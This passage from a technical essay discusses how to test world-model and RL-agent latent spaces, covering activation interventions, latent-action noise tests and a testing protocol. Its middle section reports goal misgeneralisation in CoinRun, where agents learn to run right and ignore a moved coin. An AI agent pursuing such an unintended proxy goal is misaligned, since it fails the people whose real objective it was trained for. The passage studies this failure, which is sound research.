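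*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on why interventions fail. It measures how changing activations in three world models on three tasks affects the accuracy of the predicted images. Replacing an activation with the one computed from the real observation improved the next eight predictions in all nine model-task combinations. Ten methods that estimate a correction, some of them based on probes, had much smaller and less consistent effects. For the world model DIAMOND in the game Crafter, one probe-based method raised accuracy by 0.89 percentage points at the edited step, while the activation from the real observation raised it by 15.23.

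Yao and colleagues shortened the successful change to the length of an estimated one to find the cause. In some cases the shortened change had little effect, so the estimated change had been too small. In others the shortened change still helped, so the estimated direction had been wrong. A probe can place weight on any number that correlates with its target, including numbers that later layers don't use, so the network may not use the probe's direction. Of 90 combinations of method, model and task, 25 helped on validation data but did harm on new data.

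Zhang found that shifts along probe directions did change the predictions of DIAMOND and another world model in a correlated way. The two results are compatible because a shift can change a prediction without making it more accurate. Both studies measured a model's predictions, so neither shows how the shifts would change an agent's actions.

Where the tester intervenes also matters. In DreamerV3, most of the lasting effect survived when Yao and colleagues later restored the sampled latent state, but the effect disappeared when they restored the recurrent memory. A tester who read only the sampled state would miss where the effect persisted.

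None of these interventions shows that behaviour depends on the distances between latent states. To test that, we have to change the distances while keeping the information. Replacing the corridor's room encoder with the step encoder does this, since both distinguish every cell. The short-sighted planner described earlier stays in cell 1 under the room encoder but would leave it under the step encoder. An agent with a DQN-style head could learn the same moves with either encoder, so the geometry may only affect how easily it learns.

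### CLAW and the gradual fall

*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) intervened on latent actions rather than latent states. A latent action is a vector that describes the change between two video frames, and the model learns it without being given the real actions. Each vector has 32 numbers and a length of 1. In Crafter, a policy outputs a latent action, and the system carries out the real action whose recorded latent action is nearest.

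At every step, they mixed the policy's output z_π with Gaussian noise ε:

z = (1 − k) z_π + k ε

Ayalew and colleagues ran 200 episodes at each noise level k between 0 and 1. The amount of wood the agent collected fell smoothly as k rose, approaching that of random behaviour at k = 1. In their main evaluation, the policy without noise collected 4.46 pieces on average and a random policy 0.28. They conclude that neighbouring latent actions correspond to similar behaviour, and that task information is spread continuously through the space rather than concentrated in a few isolated codes.

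The result shows that the policy tolerates small errors in its latent actions. The fall to random behaviour is less informative, because the system has no other way to choose an action. The smoothness of the curve is also weak evidence against isolated codes. Suppose a latent action is a single number, +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and the system picks the nearer one. This system has only two codes, and its action flips abruptly at 0. The share of correct moves is then Φ((1 − k)/k), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This share still falls gradually, from 84 per cent at k = 0.5 to 60 per cent at k = 0.8 and 50 per cent at k = 1, because averaging over random noise hides the jump.

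The scale of the noise makes the curve even harder to interpret. In 32 dimensions, ε has a typical length of √32, or about 5.7, while the policy's output has a length of 1. In the mixture, the noise part is as long as the policy part at k = 0.15 and 5.7 times as long at k = 0.5. Only the start of the curve therefore gives much information about small changes.

A sharper test would be to move in small steps from the latent action for "left" to the one for "up" and record which real actions the system retrieves on the way. The tester could also give every real action a random vector and repeat the noise test. If performance fell just as gradually, the tester could not infer from the curve how CLAW had arranged its actions.

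The same study has better evidence from transferring latent actions between scenes. Ayalew and colleagues applied latent actions from one robot video to a different starting image. The predicted gripper followed the original motion, while the objects moved differently because they started in different places. This tests whether a specific change has the expected effect, although only in the model's predictions and for selected examples.

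Leakage measures how much worse a latent action predicts in a new scene than in its own. Low leakage suggests that the latent action is invariant to the scene, but a model that ignores its latent actions also scores low. In Crafter, a version of CLAW without its adversarial loss had a leakage of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for the full model. But its predictions depended much less on the latent action, and it reached 26.67 per cent of its planning goals, compared with 68.33 per cent for the full model.

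### Ignoring a feature that never varied

An agent can be invariant to a feature because it learned that the feature doesn't matter, or because the feature never changed during training. Suppose a green mark shows where the reward is, and both are always in cell 6 during training. The step encoder ignores the mark but still gives straight paths, smooth values and enough information to predict every reward in the training data. If we then start the robot in cell 3 and move both the mark and the reward to cell 1, the robot walks away from them to cell 6.

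Researchers have studied this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" lead to the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

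An agent that runs right will still hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The 2021 study also estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would touch it, and found that the trained agent touched it more often. The coin may therefore have had some influence, though not enough to guide the agent reliably.

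In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when an expert should take over from a PPO agent trained in this way. They trained the second policy on levels with moved coins, giving one version the game's images and another only the agent's latent states.

| Input to the second policy | Asks for help when the coin is visible | Asks for help when it is not |
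|---|---|---|
| Images | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent states | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given images clearly responded to the coin, while the policy given latent states mostly asked for help near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent states do not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the policy may have ignored a coin that the latent states did represent because ledges were a good enough clue. A probe for the coin's position would test the claim more directly.

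If a tester counted the coin as a distractor, this latent space would score better on the denoising factor for ignoring it. The test therefore has to include both changes that should alter the latent state, such as moving the coin while keeping the rest of the level fixed, and changes that should not.

Varying the feature in training can solve the problem. The 2021 study found less misgeneralisation when more training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. But agents don't always become invariant to a feature that never varied in training. In the distractor study by Luo and colleagues, agents trained with one background photograph did badly when it changed.

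Successful interventions don't rule out an unintended goal either. If we shifted a CoinRun agent's latent estimate of its distance from the right-hand wall, its behaviour might change exactly as predicted. We would learn something about how the agent works, but it would still be running to the wall instead of the coin.

### A protocol for testing a latent space

The checks that take the least work come first below, so that a tester doesn't spend time explaining a pattern that came from scale or the network's architecture.

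1. **Name the distance and the invariance.** Do this before looking at the results, because almost any encoder will look orderly by some distance. List changes that the latent state should ignore and changes that it should register.

2. **Check for collapse.** A constant encoder would pass the later tests. Measure how many directions the latent states use, then probe for every variable that the task requires, since a partial collapse can leave plenty of variance.

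3. **Normalise the scale.** Otherwise a mere change of scale can pass for smoothness. Check that a second normalisation ranks the encoders in the same order.

4. **Compare with an untrained network and with shuffled pairs.** An untrained network shows how much structure comes from the architecture and from similar-looking images. Shuffling the values or labels among the latent states shows what chance would produce. In the corridor, five values can go with five cells in 120 ways, and only the true assignment and its mirror image match step distance with a correlation of 0.99. With video, shuffle whole episodes, because neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate evidence.

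5. **Test states that the agent visits, then new ones.** Its behaviour depends on the states it reaches. The new states should vary whatever training held fixed, such as the position of the coin. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a learned invariance from an untested one.

6. **Intervene.** Predict the change in behaviour, shift the latent state, and let the agent act for several steps. Random shifts of the same length show whether the direction matters or any disturbance would do. Inserting a real latent state from another situation shows whether a change at this point can affect behaviour at all, which makes a failed shift easier to interpret. A shift that should leave the action alone checks that the effect is specific. If the claim is about distances, also change the distances while keeping the information.
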